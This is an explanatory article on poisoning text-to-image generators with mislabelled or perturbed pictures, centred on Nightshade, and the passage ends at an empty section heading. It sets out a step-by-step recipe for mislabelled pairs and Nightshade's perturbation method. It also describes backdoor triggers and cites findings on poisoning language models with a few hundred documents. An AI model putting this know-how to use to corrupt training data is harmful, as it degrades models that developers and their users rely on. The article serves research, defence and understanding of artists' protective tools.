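# Poisoning image generators with mislabelled pictures, and the tools artists use to do it

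## How image generators learn from captioned pictures, and where a wrong caption enters

A text-to-image generator, such as Stable Diffusion, Midjourney or DALL-E, is a program that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Developers train the generator on an enormous number of captioned pictures until it can draw what a caption describes. They take most of these pictures from the open web, often without asking the people who made them.

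Data poisoning means tampering with training material so that the finished model malfunctions. With image generators, the usual aim is to corrupt the link the model learns between a word and what it describes. Some artists now do this as a defence. A group at the University of Chicago around Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng has released two programs for them. Glaze is meant to stop people copying an artist's style, and Nightshade turns ordinary-looking pictures into bad training material. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) reports that the program of the same name was downloaded 250,000 times in its first five days.

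Suppose several hundred photographs of cats on the web are captioned "handbag". A model that trains on enough of them learns the error and draws cats when a user asks for a handbag. A concept is any word or phrase for an object or style that a model learns to draw, such as "handbag" or "cubism". Here "handbag" is the attacked concept, and "cat", which the poisoned model draws instead, is the substitute concept. This example is hypothetical, but Shan and colleagues made similar swaps, so that models drew cats when asked for dogs and forks when asked for handbags.

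### One training pair, step by step

A training pair is a picture and the caption it is trained with. In a correctly captioned pair, for example, a photograph of a handbag on a table has the caption "a leather handbag on a table". Most current generators are latent diffusion models. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design to reduce the computation needed for training.

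An image encoder first compresses the photograph into a much smaller grid of numbers, called features, which keep the content and drop detail that people barely notice. The generator learns about the picture only from this grid. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes an encoder that shrinks each side by a factor of 16, so a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 cells.

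A text encoder turns the caption into numbers too. Early models took this encoder from CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture and a text match. Newer ones mostly use language models, as Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe in *i1*.

The training program then adds random noise to the grid, sometimes a little and sometimes so much that almost nothing of the handbag is left. The network receives the noisy grid, the noise level and the encoded caption, and has to work out what noise went in. Rombach and colleagues write the quantity that training minimises as

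$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise that the program actually added, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's guess, $z_t$ is the grid at noise level $t$, and $\tau(y)$ is the encoded caption. So the score is the squared error of the guess, averaged over many pictures and noise levels. After each batch of pairs the program adjusts the network's weights slightly to make that error smaller. (Most leading systems now train with flow matching, a close relative of this objective, and the caption plays the same part in it.)

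To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, using the user's prompt the way it used captions in training. A decoder then turns the final grid into pixels.

The caption makes the network's guess easier. It adds little when the noise is light, because the handbag is still visible. Under heavy noise, the caption is nearly the only clue to what the picture shows, so a network that uses it well gets a lower error.

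The formula measures only the error of the network's guess and doesn't check whether the caption is true, so a wrong caption can affect training. If a photograph of a cat is captioned "handbag", the error for that pair falls when the network associates the word "handbag" with ears and whiskers. One such pair changes the weights very slightly, and every correctly captioned picture of a handbag moves them back. The outcome therefore depends on how many pairs of each kind there are and how consistently each kind moves the weights in one direction.

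### Cross-attention ties words to regions

Cross-attention connects the caption to the picture. The network computes a list of numbers, called a query, for each cell of the noisy grid, and another list, called a key, for each word of the caption. It compares every query with every key, and the better they match, the more weight that word gets for that cell. Each cell then receives a weighted average of the information attached to the words. In symbols, this is $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^T/\sqrt{d})\,V$, where $Q$ is the queries, $K$ is the keys, $V$ is the information attached to each word, and $d$ is the length of each query and key.

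Each combination of cell and word has its own weight, so researchers can plot the weights of a single word as a map over the picture. Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, did this for Google's Imagen and found that the weights linked the pixels of a bear to the word "bear". The maps also help determine the layout of the picture. When Hertz and colleagues kept the maps from one picture and changed a word in the prompt, the model put the new object into the old layout. They also found that the layout forms in the early steps of generation, when the noise is heaviest, which fits the idea that the words have most of their influence in those steps.

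Rombach and colleagues trained the text encoder together with the rest of the network, but Ding, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* that trainers now normally leave both the text and image encoders fixed. Qwen-Image-2.0 also uses a frozen text encoder. With both encoders fixed, training on false captions changes only the link between them. The text encoder still produces the same numbers for "handbag" as before, and the image encoder still produces the same features for a cat.

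Many newer generators no longer have a separate cross-attention component. Zeng and colleagues describe designs that put the pieces of the picture and the caption into one sequence, where they can all attend to one another. The link between words and picture regions, which a false caption corrupts, still exists in these models. *Seg4Diff* (2025) shows strong agreement between words and picture regions in certain layers, and *ConceptAttention* (2025) extracts maps of where a concept such as "cat" or "sky" lies in a picture.

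### Where the pairs come from

The best-documented source is LAION-5B, a public collection that Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe in *LAION-5B*. They searched Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, for images with alt text, the short description that a site's owner attaches to a picture for screen readers or in case the picture fails to load. Alt text often makes a poor caption. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) mentions boilerplate, spam and text that does not match the image at all.

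Schuhmann and colleagues used CLIP to filter LAION's pairs of pictures and captions. OpenAI had trained CLIP on 400 million captioned pictures to convert pictures and text into numbers that are close together when the text fits the picture. LAION used this closeness as a score and dropped English pairs below 0.28 and all other pairs below 0.26. This removed around 90% of some 50 billion pairs and left 5.85 billion. Stable Diffusion was trained on subsets of those pairs.

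Website owners write their own alt text, so they can plant a false caption without special access. Shan and colleagues note that ordinary visitors would hardly notice, because browsers show alt text only when the image does not load. A blind visitor using a screen reader surely would notice if a photograph of a cat were described as a handbag. The CLIP score is a more serious obstacle because it is designed to catch this kind of mismatch.

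Curation has become much stricter since 2022. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) describes an open dataset of 103.8 million pairs, selected from 2.9 billion. The dataset kept 46.3 million of LAION's 2.1 billion English pairs, or about one in 45. Most of the reduction came from two filters that removed low-resolution and unattractive pictures, cutting LAION and a second large web collection to about 91 million images. Large, attractive pictures pass both filters, and artists' portfolios are full of them, so the reduction doesn't measure how well curation removes poison. Aubin and colleagues also replaced the web captions with machine-written ones, as many developers now do.

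Many leading companies release a model's weights but, as Zeng and colleagues complain, not its training data or the method used to assemble it. Outsiders therefore usually cannot tell which pictures a model was trained on, let alone whether any were poisoned.

### Three kinds of training

Claims about poisoning often sound contradictory because they concern different kinds of training.

Training from scratch starts with random weights and uses the whole collection of pairs. It produces a base model, a general-purpose generator that many people use. Shan and colleagues cite 150,000 hours of GPU time, or $600,000, for training the first version of Stable Diffusion.

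Because of that cost, developers often prefer continued training, in which they update an existing base model on newly collected pairs. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 were both made this way from earlier versions, and companies such as NovelAI and Lensa have updated public models for their own products. The Qwen team has automated much of the cycle. Its system collects cases where the model failed, gathers new data to fill apparent gaps in its training, and starts the next round. People mainly review the data.

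Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of pictures for a narrow purpose. A hobbyist often needs only 10 to 20 pictures to copy one artist's style.

The effect of the same few hundred bad pairs depends on how the model is trained. A model trained from scratch starts with no concept of a handbag, but the poison competes with every correctly captioned handbag picture in the collection. In continued training, the poison has to overturn what the base model has already learned from a great many clean handbag pictures, but the bad pairs make up a larger share of the data because the new batch is far smaller than the original collection. When someone fine-tunes a model on one artist's work and the artist has treated every picture, there may be almost no clean data. Glaze relies on roughly this situation, but Nightshade cannot. Success or failure in one setting is therefore weak evidence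 about the others. Terms also vary between papers. Ding and colleagues, for instance, use "fine-tuning" for what is called continued training here.

### Mislabelled pairs, disguised poison and backdoors

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines poisoning broadly, as an attack during the training stage of a machine-learning system. Its taxonomy (NIST, 2025) separates attacks where the attacker controls the labels from those where the attacker controls only the examples, which gives two kinds of poison for image generators.

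A mislabelled pair is an unaltered picture with a caption that names something else, such as a picture of a cat captioned "handbag". Researchers call this dirty-label poison. It is easy to make, but anyone who looks at the picture and caption together can easily spot it.

In disguised poison, called clean-label poison in the literature, the caption matches what people see in the picture. A picture of a handbag is captioned "handbag", but someone has added a perturbation, a small, calculated change to the pixels that is meant to be hard for people to see and to mislead a model. The perturbation shifts the output of the image encoder so that the picture's features resemble those of a cat. The generator learns from these features, so it comes to connect "handbag" with cats, much as it would have from a mislabelled pair. Nightshade works this way. TechSpot's *Nightshade, a free tool to poison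 AI data scraping, is now available* repeats an example from the tool's makers, a cow in a green field that a model mistakes for a large leather purse lying in the grass.

Disguise also suits artists because they control their pictures but not the captions a company ends up using. A machine-written caption would replace a false one. Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, give the example of a statue captioned "cat", which the captioning model would relabel "statue".

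Both kinds of poison differ from a backdoor, though news reports sometimes confuse them. A backdoored model behaves normally until a secret trigger appears in the prompt. *Awakening the Hydra* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that draws a correct stop sign on request, but draws something like a speed limit sign when the prompt also contains the trigger. The trigger can be almost invisible. In one attack that *BlackMirror* (2026) examines, it is the "ô" in "a phôto of a dog".

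Someone who plants a backdoor wants the model to look normal to everyone else, and in many published attacks they can alter the model's weights or training procedure directly. Poisoning an everyday word such as "handbag" needs no trigger and affects every user who types that word. The attacker only has to get pictures into the training data, but a developer who tests the word will see the damage.

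### Four views of what follows

Few researchers dispute that false pairs can teach a model false associations. They disagree about how much this matters outside the laboratory.

Shan and colleagues argue that a small number of poisoned pictures is enough. A training set may contain billions of pictures, but only a tiny fraction of them show any one concept, and the poisoned pictures have to outweigh only that fraction.

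Sceptics answer that a large developer has plenty of correctly captioned pictures of handbags to dilute the poisoned ones, and may discard or recaption the bad pairs before training starts.

Other critics worry more about the artists than the models. They argue that if someone can remove the perturbation from a picture, the tools give a false sense of security to people who might otherwise have kept their work offline. MediaNama (2024) reported that Nightshade's developers had warned it was unlikely to stay effective for long.

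The tools' makers reply that a tool can be useful even if it can be beaten. MediaNama quotes them as saying that Nightshade's goal is "to increase the cost of training on unlicensed data", and Zhao, on a University of Chicago podcast, spoke of giving copyright "a little bit of teeth". On this view, a tool does enough if it makes scraping without permission more expensive than paying for a licence.

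## The case that a few hundred mislabelled pairs are enough

Before 2023, researchers usually measured a poisoning attack by the share of the training set it had to corrupt. Shan and colleagues collect the standard figures. Planting a backdoor in an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, required corrupting more than 5% of the training pictures, and making a classifier worse at everything required more than 20%. One backdoor attack on an image generator poisoned half of the dataset. If a generator trains on 600 million pictures, even 1% is six million, more than any ordinary group of artists could supply.

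Shan and colleagues reply that these percentages are calculated from the wrong total, because the poison only has to outweigh the pictures of the attacked concept. Those pictures are scarce, which they call "concept sparsity".

### How many pictures stand behind one word

"Nightshade: Prompt-Specific Poisoning Attacks on Text-to-Image Generative Models" measures how often concepts appear in LAION-Aesthetic, a subset of LAION-5B with 600 million pairs of pictures and captions. The captions contain 22,833 valid English words, and the paper counts every noun among them as a concept. A concept's word frequency is roughly the share of captions that contain the word. It is about 0.1% for "dog" and 0.04% for "fantasy". More than 92% of the concepts have a word frequency below 0.04%, which corresponds to fewer than 240,000 pictures each.

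A model learns what a handbag looks like partly from pictures captioned "purse", because its text encoder turns the two words into similar numbers. Counting only the captions that say "handbag" therefore understates how many correctly labelled pictures an attacker has to overcome. For this reason, Shan and colleagues also counted semantic frequency, which adds the pictures for related words. They treated two words as related if the distance between their numbers in CLIP's text encoder was below 4.8, a threshold based on the distances between known synonyms. Even by this count, more than 92% of concepts each have less than 0.2% of the collection, or fewer than 1.2 million pictures.

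Here are some of the words they looked up, all common in prompts for Midjourney, with the percentages converted into approximate numbers of pictures:

| Concept | Word frequency | Pictures | Semantic frequency | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| portrait | 0.17% | 1,020,000 | 3.28% | 19,700,000 |
| fantasy | 0.040% | 240,000 | 0.047% | 282,000 |
| anime | 0.027% | 162,000 | 0.036% | 216,000 |
| neon | 0.024% | 144,000 | 0.93% | 5,600,000 |
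| alien | 0.0087% | 52,000 | 0.012% | 72,000 |

"Neon" and "anime" are equally rare by word frequency, but "neon" has about 26 times as many pictures by semantic frequency, which also counts related words. When Shan and colleagues attacked 15 objects of varying rarity, the rarer ones were easier to corrupt, and semantic frequency tracked the difficulty much better than word frequency did.

Sparsity makes the task about a thousand times smaller, but it doesn't bring the number of mislabelled pairs needed down to a few hundred. The paper's abstract gives the number of pictures per concept as "on the order of thousands", but 0.1% of 600 million is 600,000 pictures of dogs. If it took one mislabelled picture to offset each clean one, almost no one could poison "dog". For a few hundred to be enough, each mislabelled pair has to count for more than a clean one, or training has to leave the clean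 pairs little chance to counteract the mislabelled ones.

The idea of counting poisoned pictures instead of measuring their percentage predates Shan and colleagues. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), a study of attacks on CLIP, credits Carlini and Terzis with a similar hypothesis in 2022. In its tests, success rose quickly once there were enough poisoned samples and then levelled off, at 35 samples per target image in one type of attack. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found a similar pattern in language models. 250 documents could plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. This result applies only partly to mislabelled pictures of handbags, because a secret trigger hardly occurs in clean text and so the poisoned documents have no competition, whereas every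 correctly labelled picture of a handbag competes with the false ones.

### The recipe

Making mislabelled pairs takes no technical skill. To make a model draw cats for "handbag", an attacker following the method of Shan and colleagues would:

1. choose a substitute concept unrelated to the attacked one, here "cat";
2. collect captions that contain the word "handbag", leaving out any that mention a cat;
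3. collect photographs that clearly show cats, with no handbag anywhere in them;
4. give each photograph one of the captions, and post it online with that caption as its alt text.

The exclusions in steps 2 and 3 ensure that each pair links the word "handbag" only to a cat. If the caption were "a cat beside a handbag", the network could link the whiskers to the word "cat" and keep its existing association for "handbag". If a handbag were visible behind the cat, the caption would be partly true, and the pair would slightly reinforce the meaning the attacker wants to erase.

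Shan and colleagues apply the rule about unrelated concepts rather loosely. Some of their examples turn dogs into cats and sports cars into Teslas, though others, such as cars into cows, fit the rule better.

### Why one repeated error does more than many different ones

Suppose that a share $p$ of the pictures captioned "handbag" show cats and the rest show handbags. The training objective rewards a model for matching the pictures that go with each caption, so a model that matched them perfectly would reproduce the mixture:

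$$P(\text{picture} \mid \text{“handbag”}) = (1-p)\,P_{\text{handbag}} + p\,P_{\text{cat}}$$

With $p$ at 0.2, one picture in five would be a cat. If the same 20% of captions were instead wrong at random, the pictures would show cats, bridges, bowls of soup and thousands of other things, each making up a tiny part of the 20%. The wrong pairs would change the network's weights in different directions, so the changes would largely cancel, leaving a weak effect that doesn't favour any particular picture.

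Shan and colleagues argue that clean pictures of handbags partly interfere with each other's effect on the model's weights, because the handbags differ in shape, colour and background and the captions mention other things too. Pairs that all push from "handbag" towards "cat" can then have more influence than their number suggests. This is plausible, but photographs of cats vary too, and simply mislabelling them does nothing to make them more alike. The advantage should be greater for poison that an attacker has deliberately made uniform.

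*Slight Corruption in Pre-training Data Makes Better Diffusion Models* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2024) is a good test of the claim about random errors. The researchers trained more than 50 generators on data they had deliberately corrupted. For generators trained on ImageNet, a collection of pictures in 1,000 labelled classes, they changed some labels to random other classes. For those trained on Conceptual Captions, a collection of about 3.3 million captioned web pictures, they swapped the captions of randomly chosen pairs. The share of wrong labels or captions ranged from zero to 20%.

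Corruption of up to about 7.5% made the models' pictures more varied and closer to real ones, but beyond that almost every measure began to worsen. The usual measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a large set of generated pictures with a set of real ones; lower is better. Late in training, an ImageNet model with 2.5% of its labels wrong had an FID of 8.98, compared with 10.12 for the same model trained on clean labels. Chen and colleagues think the errors keep a model from fitting its training examples too closely.

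They back this up with a simplified mathematical model, in which the pictures of each class form a single bell-shaped cloud and random noise disturbs the numbers that stand for the label. With clean labels, the generated pictures for class $k$ follow the distribution $\mathcal{N}(\hat\mu_k, \Sigma_k)$, where $\hat\mu_k$ is the average of the training pictures with that label and $\Sigma_k$ describes how they spread around it. With noise of strength $\gamma$, the distribution becomes

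$$\mathcal{N}\!\left(\frac{\hat\mu_k}{1+\gamma^2},\; \Sigma_k + \frac{\gamma^2}{1+\gamma^2}\lVert\hat\mu_k\rVert^2 I\right)$$

So the average shrinks slightly and the cloud widens by the same amount in every direction, but neither change moves handbags towards cats. Consistently labelling cats as handbags does, because it changes $\hat\mu_k$ itself. If a share $p$ of the pictures labelled "handbag" are cats, the average becomes $(1-p)\mu_{\text{handbag}} + p\,\mu_{\text{cat}}$, and the cloud shifts straight towards the cats.

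Shan and colleagues used a million pairs from the same Conceptual Captions collection in one of their tests, so their results can be roughly compared with those of Chen and colleagues. When Chen and colleagues swapped 2.5% of the captions, more than 80,000 were wrong, and the model improved. Shan and colleagues needed only 500 wrong captions to make one concept fail most of the time.

The comparison is only rough because the two groups measured different things. FID measures a model's output as a whole, so it would barely change if the model lost one class in a thousand. Chen and colleagues also never tested a consistent swap, in which one thing is always labelled as the same other thing. In one experiment they confined the errors to a limited group of ImageNet classes, but the new labels within that group were still random. In another they had GPT-4 rewrite captions to make them wrong, which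 is closer to the mistakes found on the web but still isn't a consistent swap. Their results support the claim that random errors do little harm in small amounts, but don't show how much harm consistent errors do.

Random errors cause trouble when there are enough of them. *Robust Learning of Diffusion Models with Extremely Noisy Conditions* (2025) reports that even a leading method for coping with bad labels often collapsed in training when more than 60% of the labels in CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, were random. Researchers also study consistent errors. *Label-Noise Robust Diffusion Models* (2024), for example, tests errors that always replace a class's label with that of one predefined similar class. But this research looks for ways to train despite a large share of errors, and doesn't try to find the smallest number that would ruin a model's pictures for one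 word.

Consistent errors also arise without an attacker, because captioning models tend to repeat the same kinds of mistake. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a paper on a recent image generator, reports that mid-sized captioning models miscount objects, invent attributes and misjudge where things are, and that the generator learns these errors. Checking each aspect separately improved the captions, and the generator got better at the corresponding skills.

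### What happened when researchers tried it

In 2023 and 2024, Shan and colleagues tested the attack on 121 concepts: 91 everyday objects and 30 art styles. They measured the attack success rate, the share of pictures generated for the attacked concept that do not show it. For each concept, they generated 1,000 pictures with a simple prompt such as "a photo of" the object. They then used CLIP to sort each picture into one of the 91 objects or 30 styles, and counted any picture in the wrong category as a success. They also had 185 people rate on a five-point scale how accurately the prompt described a picture, and counted the two lowest ratings as successes. Unpoisoned models scored below 8% by CLIP, which is roughly the error rate to subtract from the poisoned models' CLIP scores.

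One model was trained from scratch on a million pairs. The clean data included an average of 2,260 pictures related to each attacked concept. With 500 mislabelled pairs, the attack succeeded 77% of the time according to CLIP and 82% according to human raters. With 1,000, the success rates rose to 92% and 98%. The human raters may have counted more successes because CLIP has to assign every picture to a category, so it can still classify a badly mangled handbag as a handbag.

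Five hundred pairs are 0.05% of that training set, one hundredth of the lowest old threshold. The result is also much stronger than the simple mixture formula would predict. Mislabelled pairs made up about 18% of the pictures related to the concept (500 out of 2,760), so a model that merely reproduced the mixture would have drawn the wrong thing about 18% of the time, plus its usual errors. Interference among the clean pictures could explain part of the gap. But the 2,260 clean pictures include some captioned only with related words, and if only a few hundred used the attacked word itself, the false captions may have outnumbered the true ones. The success rate also counts every failure to draw the attacked concept, including pictures that show neither that concept nor its substitute.

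The other three models were Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and DeepFloyd IF, all already trained generators that Shan and colleagues updated with 100,000 new pairs from LAION. These were harder to corrupt because they had already been trained on an average of 986,000 clean pictures per concept. With 500 mislabelled pairs, SDXL showed only weak effects. With 750 pairs, the attack succeeded 85% of the time across the three models, as judged by both CLIP and people. With 1,000 pairs, it succeeded more than 90% of the time, and SDXL produced cats when prompted for dogs and cartoons when prompted for cubism.

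The 750 mislabelled pictures overturned what the model had learned from nearly a million earlier ones, but those earlier pictures were not in the new batch. If the 100,000 new pairs mentioned dogs about as often as LAION-Aesthetic does, only around 100 of them were about dogs, and the false ones outnumbered them by more than seven to one. (An appendix to the paper gives the update as 50,000 pairs, which would double the imbalance.) The experiment shows that past training doesn't protect a model well when nearly all the new pictures it sees for a word are mislabelled. It is weaker evidence about an update with plenty of correctly labelled pictures of the same thing.

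Styles were easier to corrupt than objects. Shan and colleagues suggest that this is because a style shows in the whole picture, so a false caption about style affects more of it than a false caption about an object. Under cross-attention, every region of a cubist painting can affect what the model learns about the word "cubism", but only a few regions of a street scene are relevant to "handbag". They did not test this explanation separately. The difference helps artists who want to use poison, since their style is often what they most want to protect.

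### Newer models in 2025

These models are all old now, so it matters whether the result holds for later designs. In 2025, Wu and colleagues tested plain mislabelled pairs as a baseline for a more elaborate attack. They fine-tuned three generators on 12,500 pairs each and attacked 25 concepts at once, chosen at random from the 100 most common in their data, with 125 mislabelled pairs per concept. The attack success rate, as measured by CLIP, was 0.85 for Stable Diffusion 2.1, 0.93 for SDXL and 1.00 for FLUX. FLUX, from Black Forest Labs, is much larger and uses a transformer, the newer type of network. A clean Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored about 0.09. Repeating the test on that model with two picture collections and three captioning models gave success rates from 0.83 to 0.92.

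So neither size nor a newer architecture protected the models. The ranking among the three is less reliable, because Wu and colleagues judged only ten pictures per concept, or 250 per model, and SDXL and FLUX differed by only about 17 pictures.

The dose of 125 was also larger than it looks. With 25 concepts under attack, each accounting for 1% of the training pairs, a quarter of all pairs were false, more than the 20% that researchers once thought necessary to ruin a classifier. Going by the step counts and batch sizes that Wu and colleagues report, Stable Diffusion 2.1 trained on every picture about 100 times, SDXL about 50 times and FLUX about 25 times. A developer who updates a model on millions of fresh pictures would train it on each false pair far less often, among far more clean ones.

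In both studies the researchers also put the mislabelled pairs straight into the training data, so none had to pass a CLIP filter like LAION's.

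## Nightshade: hiding the wrong label inside the picture

Plain mislabelled image-caption pairs can corrupt a model, but they are impractical for artists. Suppose an illustrator who draws handbags doesn't want image generators to learn from the drawings. Captioning a handbag drawing "cat" would attack the word "cat" and leave "handbag" unaffected. To attack "handbag", the illustrator would have to fill a portfolio with pictures of cats captioned "handbag". Either way, the false captions would mislead customers and people using screen readers, and make search results less accurate.

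The illustrator would also need hundreds of these pairs, and a developer could find them without much trouble. Shawn Shan, Nightshade's lead author, told Jon Keegan of The Markup that plain mislabelling is "fairly easy to remove", because people and many automated systems can detect that the picture and the text don't match (*Meet Nightshade*).

Nightshade disguises the poison, so the illustrator can post real drawings of handbags with truthful captions and still corrupt what a model learns about the word "handbag". Shan and colleagues wanted it to work with fewer pictures than plain mislabelled pairs require, and to go unnoticed by both people and software. *LightShed*, by Foerster, Behrouzi and Rieger, has since detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures without flagging clean ones, and could also remove the poison.

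### From a truthful picture to a poisoned one

Someone who wants to poison "handbag" starts with a pool of ordinary, correctly captioned pictures of handbags. The instructions for *nightshade-release*, the University of Chicago team's research code, call for more than 500 pictures, from which the code selects 100.

Nightshade selects pairs whose captions are almost entirely about the attacked concept, such as "A leather handbag" when the concept is "handbag". If it used a pair captioned "A woman with a handbag waits for a train", much of the effect would be on "woman" and "train". To make the selection, Nightshade uses a text encoder to turn each caption into numbers, and keeps captions whose numbers are close to those for "handbag".

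The attacker then needs pictures of cats, the substitute concept, as targets for altering the handbag pictures. Shan and colleagues made these pictures, which they call anchor images, by repeatedly prompting an existing generator with "a photo of cat". A prompt that short tends to produce a typical cat, so the results are similar to one another. Real photographs would also work, but they vary more in colour, pose and how much of the cat is visible.

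In the last step, Nightshade alters the handbag pictures one at a time. It pairs each real picture $x_t$ with an anchor image $x_a$ and looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; D\big(F(x_t+\delta),\,F(x_a)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{LPIPS}(x_t+\delta,\,x_t)<0.07$$

Here $F$ is the image encoder and $D$ is the distance between two sets of features. The program changes the pixels of the handbag picture to bring its features as close as possible to those of the cat, while keeping the picture looking close to the original. It calculates which way to move each pixel value to bring the features closer, moves them all slightly, and repeats.

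LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, estimates how different two pictures look to a person. It compares the features that a separate, already trained network extracts from each picture, and a score of zero means no difference. A simpler alternative is to cap how much any pixel value can change. A cap allows the same change on a blank wall as on a patch of dense stitching, although people notice it far more easily on the wall. The research code uses a cap because it gives more stable results, but the University of Chicago warns that the changes are easier to see.

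This works because image encoders are not smooth, so two pictures that look the same to a person can have quite different features. A limit of 0.07 still leaves little room to change the picture, but the features can stop short of "cat" as long as they move far enough towards it, and consistently enough, for the generator to learn the wrong association.

### Why uniform poison outweighs varied clean pictures

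Shan and colleagues argue that varied clean pictures interfere with one another. This argument is stronger for Nightshade than for plain mislabelled pairs. Nightshade's pictures all have captions centred on one word and features shifted towards those of one kind of cat, so their changes to the model's weights accumulate.

A toy calculation gives a sense of the size of this effect. Suppose every training pair pushes the weights by the same distance $\ell$, and let $c$ be the average similarity between the directions of any two pushes, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Together, $n$ pairs push the weights by

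$$\ell\,\sqrt{\,n+n(n-1)\,c\,}$$

If $c$ were 0.05 for clean pictures and 0.8 for poisoned ones (invented values), 100 clean pairs would move the weights by about $24\ell$ and 100 poisoned pairs by about $90\ell$. Matching the 100 poisoned pairs would take about 390 clean ones. With these values, the poisoned pairs' uniformity makes up for being outnumbered about four to one, but not hundreds to one.

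A poisoned picture also changes the model more than a clean one does. A model that already draws handbags well makes only small errors on clean pictures of them, so those pictures hardly change it. A poisoned picture pairs the caption "handbag" with features that resemble a cat, which produces a large error and so a large correction.

Wu and colleagues saw something similar with a different kind of altered picture, made to mislead captioning models. Stable Diffusion 2.1 had a higher training error on these pictures than on unaltered ones with equally false captions, and the altered pictures also did more damage. They suspect that the higher error explains the extra damage. But the extra damage almost disappeared on SDXL and FLUX, so the pattern may not be general.

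### What artists actually run

The Nightshade app for artists works differently from the laboratory procedure. According to the University of Chicago's *Nightshade Software User Guide*, the artist loads a picture and the program suggests a one-word tag for what it shows. The artist corrects the tag if necessary and puts it in the alt text, the caption or elsewhere near the picture, while the program chooses the substitute concept.

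Artists who have never met can work together if they all disguise a given subject as the same other thing. In the guide's example, Nightshade should make all pictures of cars look like cows to a model. If one artist's cars looked like cows and another's like teapots, the errors would mostly cancel out, as they do with random mislabelling.

The guide recommends the most specific tag that fits, so a picture of Supergirl should be tagged "supergirl" and not "girl". This agrees with the finding that rare concepts are easier to corrupt, since far fewer clean pictures show Supergirl than girls in general. The guide also advises artists not to announce online that they have treated a picture, because developers could then filter it out.

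An artist can set the strength of the perturbation, and the university suggests a setting below the default for those who worry about visible marks. A second setting controls how long the program searches for a good perturbation. The university warns that on a computer without a suitable graphics card, a picture that should take 20 minutes can take five hours if other large programs are running.

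The published success rates come from carefully chosen pairs of pictures and captions. Artists can't pick the 100 best captions out of 500. They have their own pictures, one tag for each, and a reason to keep the strength low. The pictures they post are therefore probably less potent than the laboratory's, but how much less is unknown.

### The results of 2023 and 2024

Shan and colleagues tested Nightshade on the same models and concepts they had used for plain mislabelled pairs, and judged the pictures the same way. About 50 Nightshade pictures per concept gave a success rate of 70 to 80%, and 200 gave more than 84%.

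It had taken 500 plain mislabelled pairs to reach 77% in the model trained from scratch, and 750 to reach 85% in the three existing models. Disguised poison thus needed between a tenth and roughly a quarter as many samples, even though the pictures still looked right for their captions. The claim in the paper's abstract that fewer than 100 samples can "completely control" the output for a prompt in SDXL is stronger than these averages support.

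The success rate also understates the damage, since CLIP can count even a badly distorted handbag as correct. Among the pictures that still counted as correct, Shan and colleagues found that people considered only 40% usable after 25 poisoned samples, and 20% after 50. So a model can become largely useless for a word well before it starts drawing something else.

Shan and colleagues also adapted their earlier program, Glaze, to the same job, and it took about 800 samples. Glaze pulls each picture towards a copy of itself in another style, so every picture has a different target. Nightshade's targets are all typical examples of one thing. The comparison fits the argument about uniformity, but the two programs differ in other ways, so we can't tell from it how much of the gap is due to the targets.

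The attack still succeeded 89 to 91% of the time when prompts for the attacked concept were longer and more varied than the simple one used for scoring. It also spread to related words, such as "puppy" when the target was "dog".

These tests have the same weakness as the tests of plain mislabelled pairs. By the same estimate as before, the update to the existing models included about 100 clean pictures of dogs, so the 200 poisoned ones outnumbered them two to one, though this was a much smaller advantage than the 750 plain pairs had. For the model trained from scratch, Shan and colleagues put the dose needed at only around 2% of the number of related clean pictures. This result is more impressive because the clean pictures were in the same training run as the poison.

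### One outside test

Only one independent test of Nightshade's poisoning effect seems to have been published, and it is partial. Researchers at Korea University, Microsoft and KAIST used Nightshade as one of the attacks in *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which aimed to show that a sturdier image encoder resists attacks.

They used the released research code, with its cap on pixel changes, and tested eight swaps: cakes into cars, cats into dogs, hats into horses, boats into birds, and the reverse of each. They further trained an existing generator on 10,000 pictures from LAION-Aesthetic for ten passes. They then generated 100 pictures from each resulting model with the prompt "A photo of" the attacked concept. They counted the attack as successful if the CLIP score between a picture and its prompt fell below 0.25.

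With the standard Stable Diffusion encoder, the model was "easily attacked even at low poisoning ratios", and in one example it drew a car when asked for a cake. Lee and colleagues give the success rates only as curves on a graph, so they confirm the basic effect but not Shan and colleagues' numbers.

The conditions also favoured the attack. The perturbations had a looser limit on appearance than the application's, so they were more visible. In one series of tests, 100 of the 10,000 training pictures (1%) were poisoned. If "dog" were as frequent as it is in LAION-Aesthetic, a set that size would include only about ten clean pictures of dogs. The tests show that the released code works when poisoned pictures of a concept far outnumber clean ones, but not what happens when clean pictures are plentiful.

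Lee and colleagues then repeated the test with their own encoder. They had made it by training the standard encoder further on 100,000 pictures, so that a picture and its perturbed copy would have similar features. This took about seven hours on four graphics cards. With the new encoder, the attack mostly failed, even when they let pixel values move by 15 out of 255, a change people can clearly see.

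This is good evidence that Nightshade's poison depends on the encoder. If it worked through something else about the pictures, changing the encoder should have made less difference. Poison computed specifically against the hardened encoder would be a harder test of the defence.

### Does the poison carry over to other models?

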